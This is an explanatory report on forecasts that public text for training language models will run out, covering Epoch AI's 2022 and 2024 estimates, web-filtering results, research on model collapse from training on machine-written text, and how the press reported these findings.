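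Villalobos and colleagues did not expect AI to stall in 2026. Their dates hold only if datasets keep growing as before and nobody learns to get more out of the same text, assumptions they called "unrealistic". They thought somebody probably would learn to, because text had never been scarce and researchers had hardly tried to use less of it, so easy improvements probably remained. Developers might also train on text written by models, or combine text with images. The paper briefly mentions that someone might also find better ways to pick out good text from poor sources, for example with automatic measures of quality.

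They also put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. They based this figure on estimates from some of the team rather than on their model, and combined the estimates using the geometric mean, a kind of average that gives low answers more weight. Their model showed good text almost certainly running out by 2027, yet they thought it about 80% likely that scaling would continue to 2040 without a serious slowdown from lack of data. The two forecasts are compatible because a developer who has used all the good text still has other options.

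### How the press told it

MIT Technology Review reported the forecast in November 2022, and others soon followed. In *We'll Run Out of Words Before We Run Out of Oil*, published on a financial news site that December, Ausick (2022) wrote that good text would run out decades before the world's oil, which one estimate had lasting until 2052. He repeated the forecast's range of 4.6 to 17 trillion words. The comparison with oil was misleading because the forecast was only about how large a dataset could get.

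ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and by January press coverage was applying the forecast to chatbots. According to *AI chatbots could hit a ceiling after 2026* (2023), a New Scientist article, the supply of text could run out within three years, "stalling AI progress". In *What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?*, an essay in The Atlantic, Anderson (2023) wrote that programs like ChatGPT would run out of good text by 2027, so AI's "recent hot streak" might end early. Both articles turned a forecast about the size of datasets into a possible date for the end of AI progress, an outcome Epoch AI itself thought unlikely.

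Other writers were more careful. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter pointed out the large margins of error and the developments that could upset the projections. The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI*, from November 2023, kept the date ranges and the condition that current trends continue, and said that things might not be as bad as they seemed. But it left out the 20% and gave a date for "low-quality image data", although the group had not tried to sort images by quality. The group also posted *Will we run out of ML data?* on LessWrong, where readers worried less about the date than about text written by models filling the web.

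Others still repeated the dates after Epoch AI had become less confident in them. In April 2024, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey that journalists often cite, reprinted the whole table. It said that good text could run out that year and again left out the 20%. The same week, in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Quach (2024) asked Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, about the figures. Sevilla said the group was now "less sure" that models needed only high-quality text, and he expected enough public text to remain for another five or six years.

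### Why the good text did not run out

Also in April 2024, Meta released its first Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained them on about 15 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words, a third more than the central estimate of all the good text in existence. Without the 8% in languages other than English, the total is still 11 trillion words. The largest model, which Meta released in July, performed about as well as GPT-4, so Meta had not simply enlarged the dataset with bad text.

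Demand had grown faster than the trend. A dataset that started at 2 trillion words in October 2022 and doubled every 15.8 months would have reached about 4.4 trillion by April 2024, and Llama 3's was more than two and a half times that size. If the estimate of supply had been right, this should have made the shortage come sooner. Llama 3's 12 trillion words are still inside the 90% interval, so they don't prove the estimate wrong on their own. But to build such a dataset by the 2022 recipe, Meta would have needed something like 5 trillion words of books, papers and code, more than the 3.6 trillion in the example above. Instead it took much of its text from the web, and had enough to cut back on subjects that the web covers too heavily, such as arts and entertainment.

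Developers had learned in the meantime that they did not need the usual mixture of web text and hand-collected sources such as books and papers. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), mainly from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the French company LightOn, tested whether web text alone could replace it. They cited the Epoch AI forecast as part of their motivation. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of GPT-3's size needed ten times as much text as the largest public English datasets contained. Collecting books and papers by hand would not supply enough, because each source needs its own processing and yields only a limited amount of text.

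They started from the raw pages in Common Crawl. First they blocked 4.6 million fraudulent or adult sites, extracted the main text of each page and dropped everything that was not in English, which left 48% of the documents. Simple rules then removed spam, repetitive pages and stray lines such as "3 likes", which cut this to 23%. Finally they searched for duplicates much more thoroughly than others had, deleting near-identical pages and long passages that appeared word for word elsewhere. About a tenth of the original documents remained, containing 5 trillion tokens. They deliberately left out Wikipedia and other well-known sources of good text so that developers could add those later.

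To compare datasets fairly, they trained models of the same design and changed only the text. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of common sense and school science.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| Common Crawl, English pages with little filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The same, after filtering | 54.3% | 58.2% |
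| The same, after removing duplicates (RefinedWeb) | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Models trained on raw web text did slightly worse than those trained on The Pile, but models trained on the cleaned version did better. Larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens of training text, matched GPT-3 models of similar size.

Part of the advantage came from the cleaning. When Penedo and colleagues filtered and deduplicated The Pile in the same way, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, which closed almost two thirds of the gap. The models were also small, and these tests measure little of what a model might learn from scientific papers or code. So the experiment doesn't show that books and papers are worthless, and the team didn't treat them that way. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes the team's Falcon models, which trained on up to 3.5 trillion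 tokens, 84% from the web and 16% from selected sources. By the team's count, web text had made up only 27% of PaLM's training data and 18% of The Pile.

The 2022 forecast had tied the amount of web text to the amount of books and papers. The RefinedWeb experiment removed the reason for doing so by showing that web text could be about as good. It did not uncover a larger supply than the group had assumed, because RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens are only 4 trillion words, fewer than the forecast had already allowed for the web. But developers could now keep adding filtered web pages for as long as the web had good ones, so the useful stock lay somewhere between the forecast's high-quality estimate of 9 trillion words and its full estimate of 740 trillion.

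Filters for picking out good text soon improved further. Penedo and colleagues had used simple rules, but Meta had its previous model, Llama 2, judge whether sample pages met a written standard, then trained a small, fast program on those judgements to score the rest. Villalobos and colleagues had listed automatic quality measures of this kind among the ways their forecast might fail. When they revised the forecast in 2024, they cited the RefinedWeb result and multiplied their estimate of the stock of good text by five.

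## The warning that models would degrade on their own output

Academic researchers soon shared the worry of some LessWrong readers that text written by models would fill the web. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, six university researchers posted a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), about what would happen to later versions of GPT once language models had written much of the text online. They concluded that the new models would get worse and that the damage would be permanent. They gave the name "model collapse" to the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. If they were right, developers could face a different shortage from the one Epoch AI had forecast, with more text than ever but too little worth learning from.

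Ilia Shumailov and Yarin Gal worked at Oxford, Zakhar Shumaylov at Cambridge, Yiren Zhao at Imperial College London and Nicolas Papernot in Toronto. The sixth, Ross Anderson of Cambridge and Edinburgh, was a computer security researcher, and the argument draws heavily on that field. The group compared machine-written text to the content farms and troll farms that had misled search engines until Google began to rank farmed articles lower. Software could now do the same on a far larger scale. They also expected a "first mover advantage" for companies that had copied the web before machine-written text became widespread, because later companies could not collect text as clean.

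A revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), appeared in Nature in July 2024, after Anderson's death. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers had attributed the degradation to the "use" of model-generated content in training. In the Nature version, they attributed it to "indiscriminate use". This narrows the claim considerably, since developers choose what they train on. Much of the later dispute was about whether the experiments resembled anything a developer would do.

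### How rare things disappear

Suppose a word occurs once in the text used to train the first model, and that the model learns its frequency perfectly. The model then writes a new dataset of the same size to train the next model. The word should appear once on average, but 37% of the time it will, by chance, not appear at all. In that case the next model never sees the word, so neither it nor any later model can write it. If the word does appear, it can still be lost by chance in the next round.

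Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens when each model sees only the output of the one before. The chance that a word survives depends on how often it occurred in the original text and on the number of generations. Their formula gives these chances:

| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
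|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Common words remain for a very long time, while rare ones start to disappear at once. Statisticians call the rare cases the tails of a distribution, after the thin ends of a bell curve, which disappear in much the same way.

Take a bell curve with a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely the values spread. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and so on. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It has to measure the spread around the sample's own average, because it doesn't know the true centre, and the numbers always lie a little closer to their own average than to any other point. As a result, the fitted variance is on average 99/100 of the previous one. Nobody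 would notice a loss of 1% in one generation, but the losses compound:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After 100 generations the expected variance is about 37% of the original. In a curve with that variance and the same centre, a value that used to turn up once in 370 draws turns up less than once in a million.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average loss of variance, but the variance in every run still eventually shrinks towards zero. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves it 1% lower than before. The average holds up because the variance grows for a time in a few runs. The curve's centre also wanders, and with the corrected method and 100 numbers per generation, its typical distance from the starting point after 100 generations is one original standard deviation.

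Larger samples slow the collapse. With a million numbers per generation, fitting by maximum likelihood would reduce the expected variance by only about 0.01% over 100 generations. Suresh and colleagues therefore concluded that collapse from sampling alone takes a long time, at least in models this simple. Larger datasets protect rare words less reliably, because a word benefits only if it appears more often in the larger dataset, and any collection of human writing contains many words that occur only once.

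Shumailov and colleagues regarded these sampling errors as the main cause of collapse and added two others. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits one bell curve to data with two humps. Training may also miss the best fit even if the model could represent it. Either error can lead a model to produce things that never occurred in human text, which the next model then learns as if they were real. The group defined early collapse as the stage when models lose the tails, and late collapse as the stage when their output has little in common with the original data and often much less variety.

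### The experiment in Nature

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the finished model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset, instead of pretraining one from scratch. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34.

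They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which made up a dataset as large as the original. They repeated this until they had nine generations trained on generated text, and ran two versions of the experiment five times each.

In the first version, they kept none of the original data and made five passes over each dataset. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, which would put the worst models near 60. In the second version, they made ten passes and mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation. The group described the resulting damage as minor, and their chart shows perplexities no higher than about 42.

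One example from the paper starts with a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continues with clumsy sentences about church architecture. The ninth-generation model continues with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The group suspected that this repetition might be causing the collapse, so they penalised it, but the models did even worse, with about double the original perplexity.

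Even the worst models predicted Wikipedia far better than the untuned model, which had a perplexity of 115, so they had still learned much of the task. The group also made the test harsher by generating text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and so removes unusual text beyond what is lost by chance. Keeping a tenth of the human data prevented most of the loss, which suggests that the danger depends heavily on how much human data developers discard.

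### The same loop with images

A group at Rice University and Stanford reached a similar conclusion about images in a preprint of July 2023. The published version, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), cited Epoch AI's forecast as one reason developers would turn to synthetic data. The group named the effect Model Autophagy Disorder. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* explains the analogy with mad cow disease, which spread because farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other cattle.

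The researchers trained a series of image generators from scratch in three arrangements. When each model learned only from images made by earlier ones, pictures of faces developed visible cross-hatching within five generations, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth. When the researchers kept the original photographs in the training set and added synthetic images, quality and variety still declined, but more slowly. In the third arrangement, which they tested on handwritten digits and bell curves, each model also received new real data, and enough of it stopped the decline. In the bell-curve simulations of this arrangement, a modest amount of synthetic data, below a certain threshold, could even help.

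Alemohammad and colleagues also studied what happens when people favour the best-looking output, as they usually do when deciding what to post. Selecting for quality kept the digits legible but made variety disappear faster, until the model drew almost the same ten digits every time. If the same holds for text, a web full of carefully chosen machine writing could read well but contain less and less unusual writing.

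### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

In most of these experiments the researchers discarded the old data after each generation, but old text doesn't disappear from the web when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when synthetic text accumulates alongside the original. They pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic.) Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. In one series the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other the researchers added them to all the earlier data.

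When the researchers replaced the training data with synthetic text, loss on the original stories rose from generation to generation. When they added the synthetic text to the existing data instead, loss stayed level or fell at every model size. The second series had more training text, so they ran a control in which the replaced dataset grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, although more slowly, which showed that keeping the original stories had prevented the decline.

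They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, the simplest kind of model fitting. Each round adds fresh noise, and if the researcher discards the old data, the errors simply add up. After n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. If the researcher keeps everything, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total is

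1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

so the error never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow. The table also includes the control, a growing dataset that is entirely synthetic, for which each round contributes 1/i.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with ever more synthetic data | Add to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

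All figures are multiples of the first model's error. The human share of the growing dataset falls towards zero in the last column, but the error stays bounded.

The result has exceptions. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even though the researchers kept all the data, and details such as glasses disappeared. Training on a growing dataset also takes more compute. If developers instead train on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, experiments suggest the loss levels off, but nobody had proved this by early 2025. The review *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) describes adding real data as only temporary relief, partly because good human data is often scarce. If the review is right, a shortage of new human text would remove the best protection against collapse.

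### One term with eight meanings

By the time the Nature version came out, much of the press was treating the warning as settled. The Wall Street Journal compared training on machine text to inbreeding, and Scientific American reported that even small amounts of it would eventually poison a model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) quote both in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the experiment with children's stories, so their paper is not an independent assessment of that experiment.

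They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three define it as a rise in error, whether a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four others are that variety shrinks to nothing, that rare cases vanish, that distinct kinds of data disappear or blur together, and that models produce things with no basis in the original data. The eighth is that extra data helps less than the scaling laws predict, the view developed in *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024).

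Collapse has so many definitions that two groups can disagree about the same result. In the image experiment where the researchers kept the original photographs, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as a failure because the models had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that collapse had not happened, because the error had stopped growing.

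Schaeffer and colleagues found similar problems in the work that started the debate. The Oxford-led group had proved that repeated fitting moves a bell curve infinitely far from the original on average, but this happens because the centre wanders, not because the tails are lost. In the preprint's language experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the term means any rise in error, or the invention of things like the jackrabbits, but not if it means that error grows without limit, that rare cases vanish or that distinct kinds of data blur together.

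They also calculated how long the simplest word-counting model would take to collapse completely, leaving only one word. The number of generations grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so with all the public text in the world, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This calculation is right, but it covers the least worrying version of the problem, because rare words can disappear much sooner. A word that occurred once is more likely than not to be gone after ten generations if each model learns only from the last, as the survival table shows. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some rare material will be lost and say nobody knows how much. Most of the reassuring experiments measured average loss, which can easily miss the disappearance of rare material.

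Researchers were still running small experiments in 2026, but with more realistic mixtures of human and machine text. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), which models machine text as an infection, uses chains of seven generations of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The share of text taken from the previous generation ranges from 0% to 100% across the chains, in steps of 25%, and the rest is fresh human writing. The theory predicts that damage levels off in the mixed chains and keeps growing only in the fully synthetic one. Whether such patterns hold for large models remains open. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines a narrower question, whether repeated training on synthetic biographies strengthens social bias.

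*SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on a tool for finding machine text in training data, tried to show that removing such text restores a model's accuracy, but its test found no loss to restore. The test did show that a filter can remove too much. Developers who make synthetic text on purpose have also reported few signs of collapse when they control how they make it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), for example, found none in models of up to 2 billion parameters trained on careful rewrites of human documents.

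### How much of the web is machine-written

The best current measure of AI writing on the web comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the pages through a program that detects machine writing. In the latest snapshot, 10% of pages showed signs that a model had written or substantially edited them.

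In early 2026 the share was about 9% on .com sites, under 5% on .org, and around 1% on .edu and .gov. Before ChatGPT was released, the detector flagged about 1% of pages, presumably almost all by mistake. If that error rate still holds, roughly one in ten of the pages it flags today was written by a human.

Pew Research Center describes other limits of the method in detail. The detector scores each page from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted everything from 0.2 upwards, so the 10% includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished. A commercial detector classified 96% of a large subsample the same way, but because most pages are human-written, two detectors would agree on most of them by chance. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

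Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share is 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and they aren't a random sample, so this figure doesn't describe all new writing. But Pew Research Center notes that Dolezal and colleagues, using the Internet Archive, also found 35% for newly published websites.

At 10% machine text, the archive is far from the conditions in the Nature experiment, where little or none of the later training data was human text. Machine text is also adding to the older human text on the web rather than replacing it, and the big laboratories already have copies of the web from before ChatGPT. The situation therefore resembles the experiments in which researchers added machine text to the human text and average error stayed under control.

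The share of machine text in a training set is harder to estimate, because developers discard most of Common Crawl before they train, as the RefinedWeb team did. A filter that favours university pages would lower the share, while one that selects for fluent, tidy prose might raise it. Developers can also screen for machine text directly, as *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes, though this would also remove some human pages.

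Machine text affects forecasts of a shortage because it inflates the apparent growth of human text. Epoch AI estimated that the stock of web text grows by up to 10% a year. If models write or edit 35% of new text, purely human text grows by at most 6.5% a year. This slower growth barely changes the date when text runs out, because demand has been growing far faster than either rate.

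## Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that public text would run out by 2032

The growth rate of up to 10% a year comes from a forecast that Villalobos and colleagues published in June 2024. The same six people had predicted in 2022 that good text would run out by about 2026. They now expected a single training run to use all the useful public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They no longer gave separate dates for good and bad text.

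Two findings by other researchers had undermined the first forecast. In their summary of the new paper, Villalobos and colleagues say that the RefinedWeb result raised their estimate of good text about fivefold, and that evidence that models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance raised it by a further factor of two to five. The estimate rose from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, so the two findings account for most of the increase.

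They also simplified the method. In 2022 they had counted words and combined five models of the supply, two of which they hardly trusted. In 2024 they counted tokens and started from a single quantity, the text on web pages that search engines can find. They reduced this figure to account for low-quality text and raised it because models can train on the same text more than once. They left private messages, images and video out of the main forecast but gave rough estimates for them in the appendices.

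### Counting the public web

Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so the group inferred it from search results. If a word appears on one in every hundred pages of a large sample, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The group did this for 100 words, from common to rare, using RefinedWeb as the sample. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate depends heavily on the source of Google's counts, because the interface for programmers, which the group used, reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page.

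An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, once the code around it is gone, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That gives

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion. The group drew each quantity at random from its range many times, and the median is probably higher because the ranges for the number of pages and for tokens per byte extend further upwards than downwards. The same calculation gives about 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, which has only 75 billion different addresses because many of its 250 billion pages are repeat visits.

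As a check, the group also estimated the text on the whole web from the number of internet users, as it had in 2022. It estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. The total for all years includes pages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web.

| Stock | Median, trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
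| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The last two rows depend on converting images into text tokens. One study had estimated that an image holds at least three tokens' worth of information, while image software often uses hundreds of tokens per image, so the group settled on about 30. People take a trillion or two photographs a year, so ten years of photographs amount to a few hundred trillion tokens. For video, the group counted each second as one image. YouTube receives about a trillion seconds of video a year and accounts for about 7% of internet traffic.

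The video figure contains an error. Ten years of uploads at 30 tokens a second, divided by 7%, come to about 4,000 trillion tokens. The published number is a third of that, which matches a rate of 10 tokens a second. The group regarded 30 as an upper bound anyway, because speech carries at most four or five tokens a second and may be most of what is useful in a video. Still, the claim that video holds only about as much as the web is weaker than the table suggests.

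The growth of the stock was harder to estimate. Estimates of the size of Google's index show no clear growth over the previous decade, although people keep writing new pages. Perhaps pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, since between 2% and 16% of links break every year. Google may also be holding its index to a fixed size, or all the estimates may miss pages from the non-Western countries where most new users live. The group estimated that the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year.

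### From raw text to an effective stock

Most of those 510 trillion tokens are no use to a developer. Villalobos and colleagues admitted that there was no accepted measure of quality, so they looked at how much text researchers had discarded when they got the best results. The RefinedWeb team kept about a tenth of all pages, or a fifth of those in English. Marion and colleagues (2023), in *When Less Is More*, filtered a web dataset to a fifth of its original size and found that models did best on the better half of what remained. From results like these, Villalobos and colleagues were 95% sure that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to their models.

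Repetition works in the other direction. Experiments suggested that reading a dataset many times could at most be worth 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. Reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes, when developers typically made between one and four, so the group capped the gain at five. Taking a fifth of the raw stock and a gain of about three,

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

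which is the effective stock that the group published, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

Under this definition, only about 100 trillion tokens are distinct usable text, and the remaining 200 trillion count second and third readings of it. At the growth rate in the forecast, datasets would pass 100 trillion tokens in late 2026, so a developer who reached the limit in 2028 would have had no fresh public text to add for some time.

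### When demand would catch up

The group projected demand in two ways, as it had in 2022. The first was to fit a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 3-fold. At that rate, the largest datasets would grow from around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to more than 1,000 trillion by the end of the decade.

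The second projection again converted affordable compute into text with the square-root rule. OpenAI and Google had not disclosed how much text they used for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but outside estimates put the models' training compute at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the rule, that much compute corresponds to 13 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion that Meta had announced for Llama 3. The two projections stay close until about 2030, after which the second slows because chips, electricity and money limit how fast compute can grow. The group weighted the two projections equally.

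The combined curve meets the effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run at that point would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4. By the square-root rule, it would need about 32 times as much text:

√(20/6 × 5 × 10²⁸) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or about 410 trillion tokens

This is a little more than 300 trillion, partly because the stock would have grown by then. The model would have about 20 trillion parameters.

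Developers who overtrain would run out of text sooner. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the same compute needs √5, or 2.2, times as much text, and the limit arrives in 2027, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To see how far companies might go, the group built a simple model of a business that earns money from each token its customers buy and divides its computers between training and serving those customers. Depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality, the best policy ranged from no overtraining to a factor of about 100, which would have used up the stock in 2025. Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about ten times the recommended ratio and the 8-billion-parameter version at nearly a hundred times. But these were fairly small models, and the group expected less overtraining at the frontier, where it costs the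 most.

### Which assumptions move the date

In a simplified version of the forecast, datasets start at 10 trillion tokens in 2024, grow 2.4-fold a year and reach a fixed stock of 300 trillion after 3.9 years. The table shows how much each assumption matters by changing one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Effective stock of 100 trillion tokens | 1.3 years earlier |
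| Effective stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | 1.4 years later |
| Stock grows by 10% a year | 0.5 years later |
| Datasets grow 1.9-fold a year | 1.4 years later |
| Datasets grow 3-fold a year | 0.8 years earlier |
| Datasets grow 3.7-fold a year | 1.3 years earlier |
| Fivefold overtraining | 0.9 years earlier |
| Hundredfold overtraining | 2.6 years earlier |

Errors in the estimated supply of text change the forecast date only slightly. If the group were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the date would move by less than a year and a half. In December 2024 Villalobos told Nature that even ten times as much text "only buys you around three years of scaling". The same arithmetic explains most of the difference between the group's two forecasts. Its estimate of useful text had risen thirtyfold, which at 2.4-fold annual growth adds just under four years, roughly the gap between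 the old median of 2024 and the new one of 2028.

Demand can move the date further, mainly through heavy overtraining, and Epoch AI's own figures for the growth of training data vary. Sevilla told Quach in April 2024 that it was growing by 200% a year, or tripling, while Epoch AI's web page on dataset trends lists a 3.7-fold annual rate. The 2.4-fold rate also comes from a period when developers were moving from the 2020 recipe to the Chinchilla rule. To make this one-time change, they had to enlarge their datasets faster than their growth in compute alone required.

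Above all, the forecast assumes that developers will keep wanting larger collections of public text, an assumption the table can't show. If they found a better use for their compute, their demand for text might never reach the supply. The paper's dates are conditional on current trends, so its calculations could be right even if developers didn't follow those trends.

### Why the group expected developers to cope

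The second half of the paper, on what developers might do next, is much more hopeful than the title. Villalobos and colleagues predicted that companies would spend far more on getting round the shortage as data became scarce relative to compute, and they expected "such efforts to succeed".

The simplest response is to keep the dataset fixed and make the model bigger, which Epoch's researchers called undertraining. They used the corrected Chinchilla formula to calculate the gain with 300 trillion tokens. At the compute-optimal size, the penalties for size and text total 0.023. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty but would keep the text penalty of 0.010, so adding parameters can reduce the total by slightly more than half. A hundredfold increase in compute would give the same improvement if text were unlimited, but with fixed text it would take between 100 and 1,000 times the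 compute to get most of it. The group thought undertraining could keep progress going, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years before a plateau.

Epoch AI considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a shortage of human text. OpenAI's models were already writing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, about as much as the high-quality text in Common Crawl. The evidence for the quality of synthetic data was strong in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers, but much less clear for ordinary prose. In the heise online interview *AI training with synthetic data*, Villalobos described how the checking might work for a book. Several copies of a model review it, others rate the reviews and pick the best, and a further group rewrites the book to fix the faults. He contrasted this with a student marking their own exam. He doubted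 that model collapse would be a big obstacle in practice, though avoiding it would take a lot of work.

They also hoped that models could learn from other kinds of data, but estimated that existing images and video would not prevent a shortage. However, the image sensors manufactured in 2020 alone could record over a thousand times the existing stock of video in a year. Genomics and astronomy produce data equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁸ tokens, but it is noisy and repetitive, and nobody had shown that it would help a language model. Villalobos told Nature that he was "not very hopeful" about such specialised collections. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic about vision. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens of text. His calculation does not show how much of that visual data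 would improve a model's writing or reasoning.

Learning more from the same text might help as much as any new source. Each year, developers needed about 2.5 times less compute to train a language model to the same performance. Some of this improvement came from learning more per token, though the group couldn't say how much. If the share was large enough, these gains could offset the shortage entirely.

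### Private text and ten million writers

Villalobos and colleagues ranked private text below these options, even though there is a lot of it. They estimated how much people had written on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then divided each site's total by its share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such platforms. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens gave a total of 3,000 trillion, while Reddit's 0.6 trillion gave only 140 trillion. They averaged the four results to get 760 trillion, which they trusted only to within a factor of ten.

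The group estimated that messaging apps added more than 1,000 trillion tokens. This figure is probably too low, because the group converted words to tokens by multiplying by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. An average message of 5.66 words is about 7 tokens, not the 4.5 given in the paper. With that correction, Meta's apps would carry about 260 trillion tokens a year instead of 165 trillion.

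The group expected that training on all the private text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, and it thought this was unlikely to happen. People had not written their messages for this purpose, so training on them would seriously breach their privacy and invite lawsuits. Social media posts are also probably worse training data than web pages, and the text belongs to rival companies that have little reason to share it.

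The group also estimated the effect of paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day of the year, would produce 70 trillion words, or about 88 trillion tokens. That is nearly as much as all the usable text on the indexed web. The writers' wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. If all the text were good enough to train on three times, a year of this work would postpone the shortage by about nine months. The group called the approach unlikely to be economical for general pretraining, though it could make sense for small amounts of specialised text.

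### How the forecast reached the public

The Associated Press ran a story on the day the summary came out, and outlets including Fortune (2024) carried it. In *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written*, O'Brien (2024) correctly reported the range of 2026 to 2032 and the reasons for the change since 2022. He did not mention the median of 2028 or that the group expected developers to find a way round the problem. Besiroglu, a member of the group, had given him little reason to mention either, comparing the search for text to a "literal gold rush" and saying there was "a serious bottleneck here". The story also wrongly described overtraining, which brings the shortage closer, as using the same sources several times, which delays it.

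O'Brien also consulted Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers who had warned about model collapse. Papernot doubted that developers needed ever larger models and compared training on machine text to photocopying a photocopy. The story also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said at a United Nations event the week before that it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens of synthetic data and feed them back in. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, or about three times the effective stock.

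This could easily be read as casting doubt on the main alternative to human text. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), an automatic transcript of the event, gives more of what Altman said. He told his interviewer that OpenAI had what it needed for its next model, and that the real issue was how to "learn more from less data". He objected to making enormous amounts of synthetic text when a better method might learn more from existing data. The group had listed better use of data among its reasons for optimism, so its view was closer to Altman's than the story suggested.

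Other coverage was less careful about the date. Live Science ran the headline *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026*, which used the earliest year in the 80% interval. The forecast gave only about a one-in-ten chance that the text would run out that soon.

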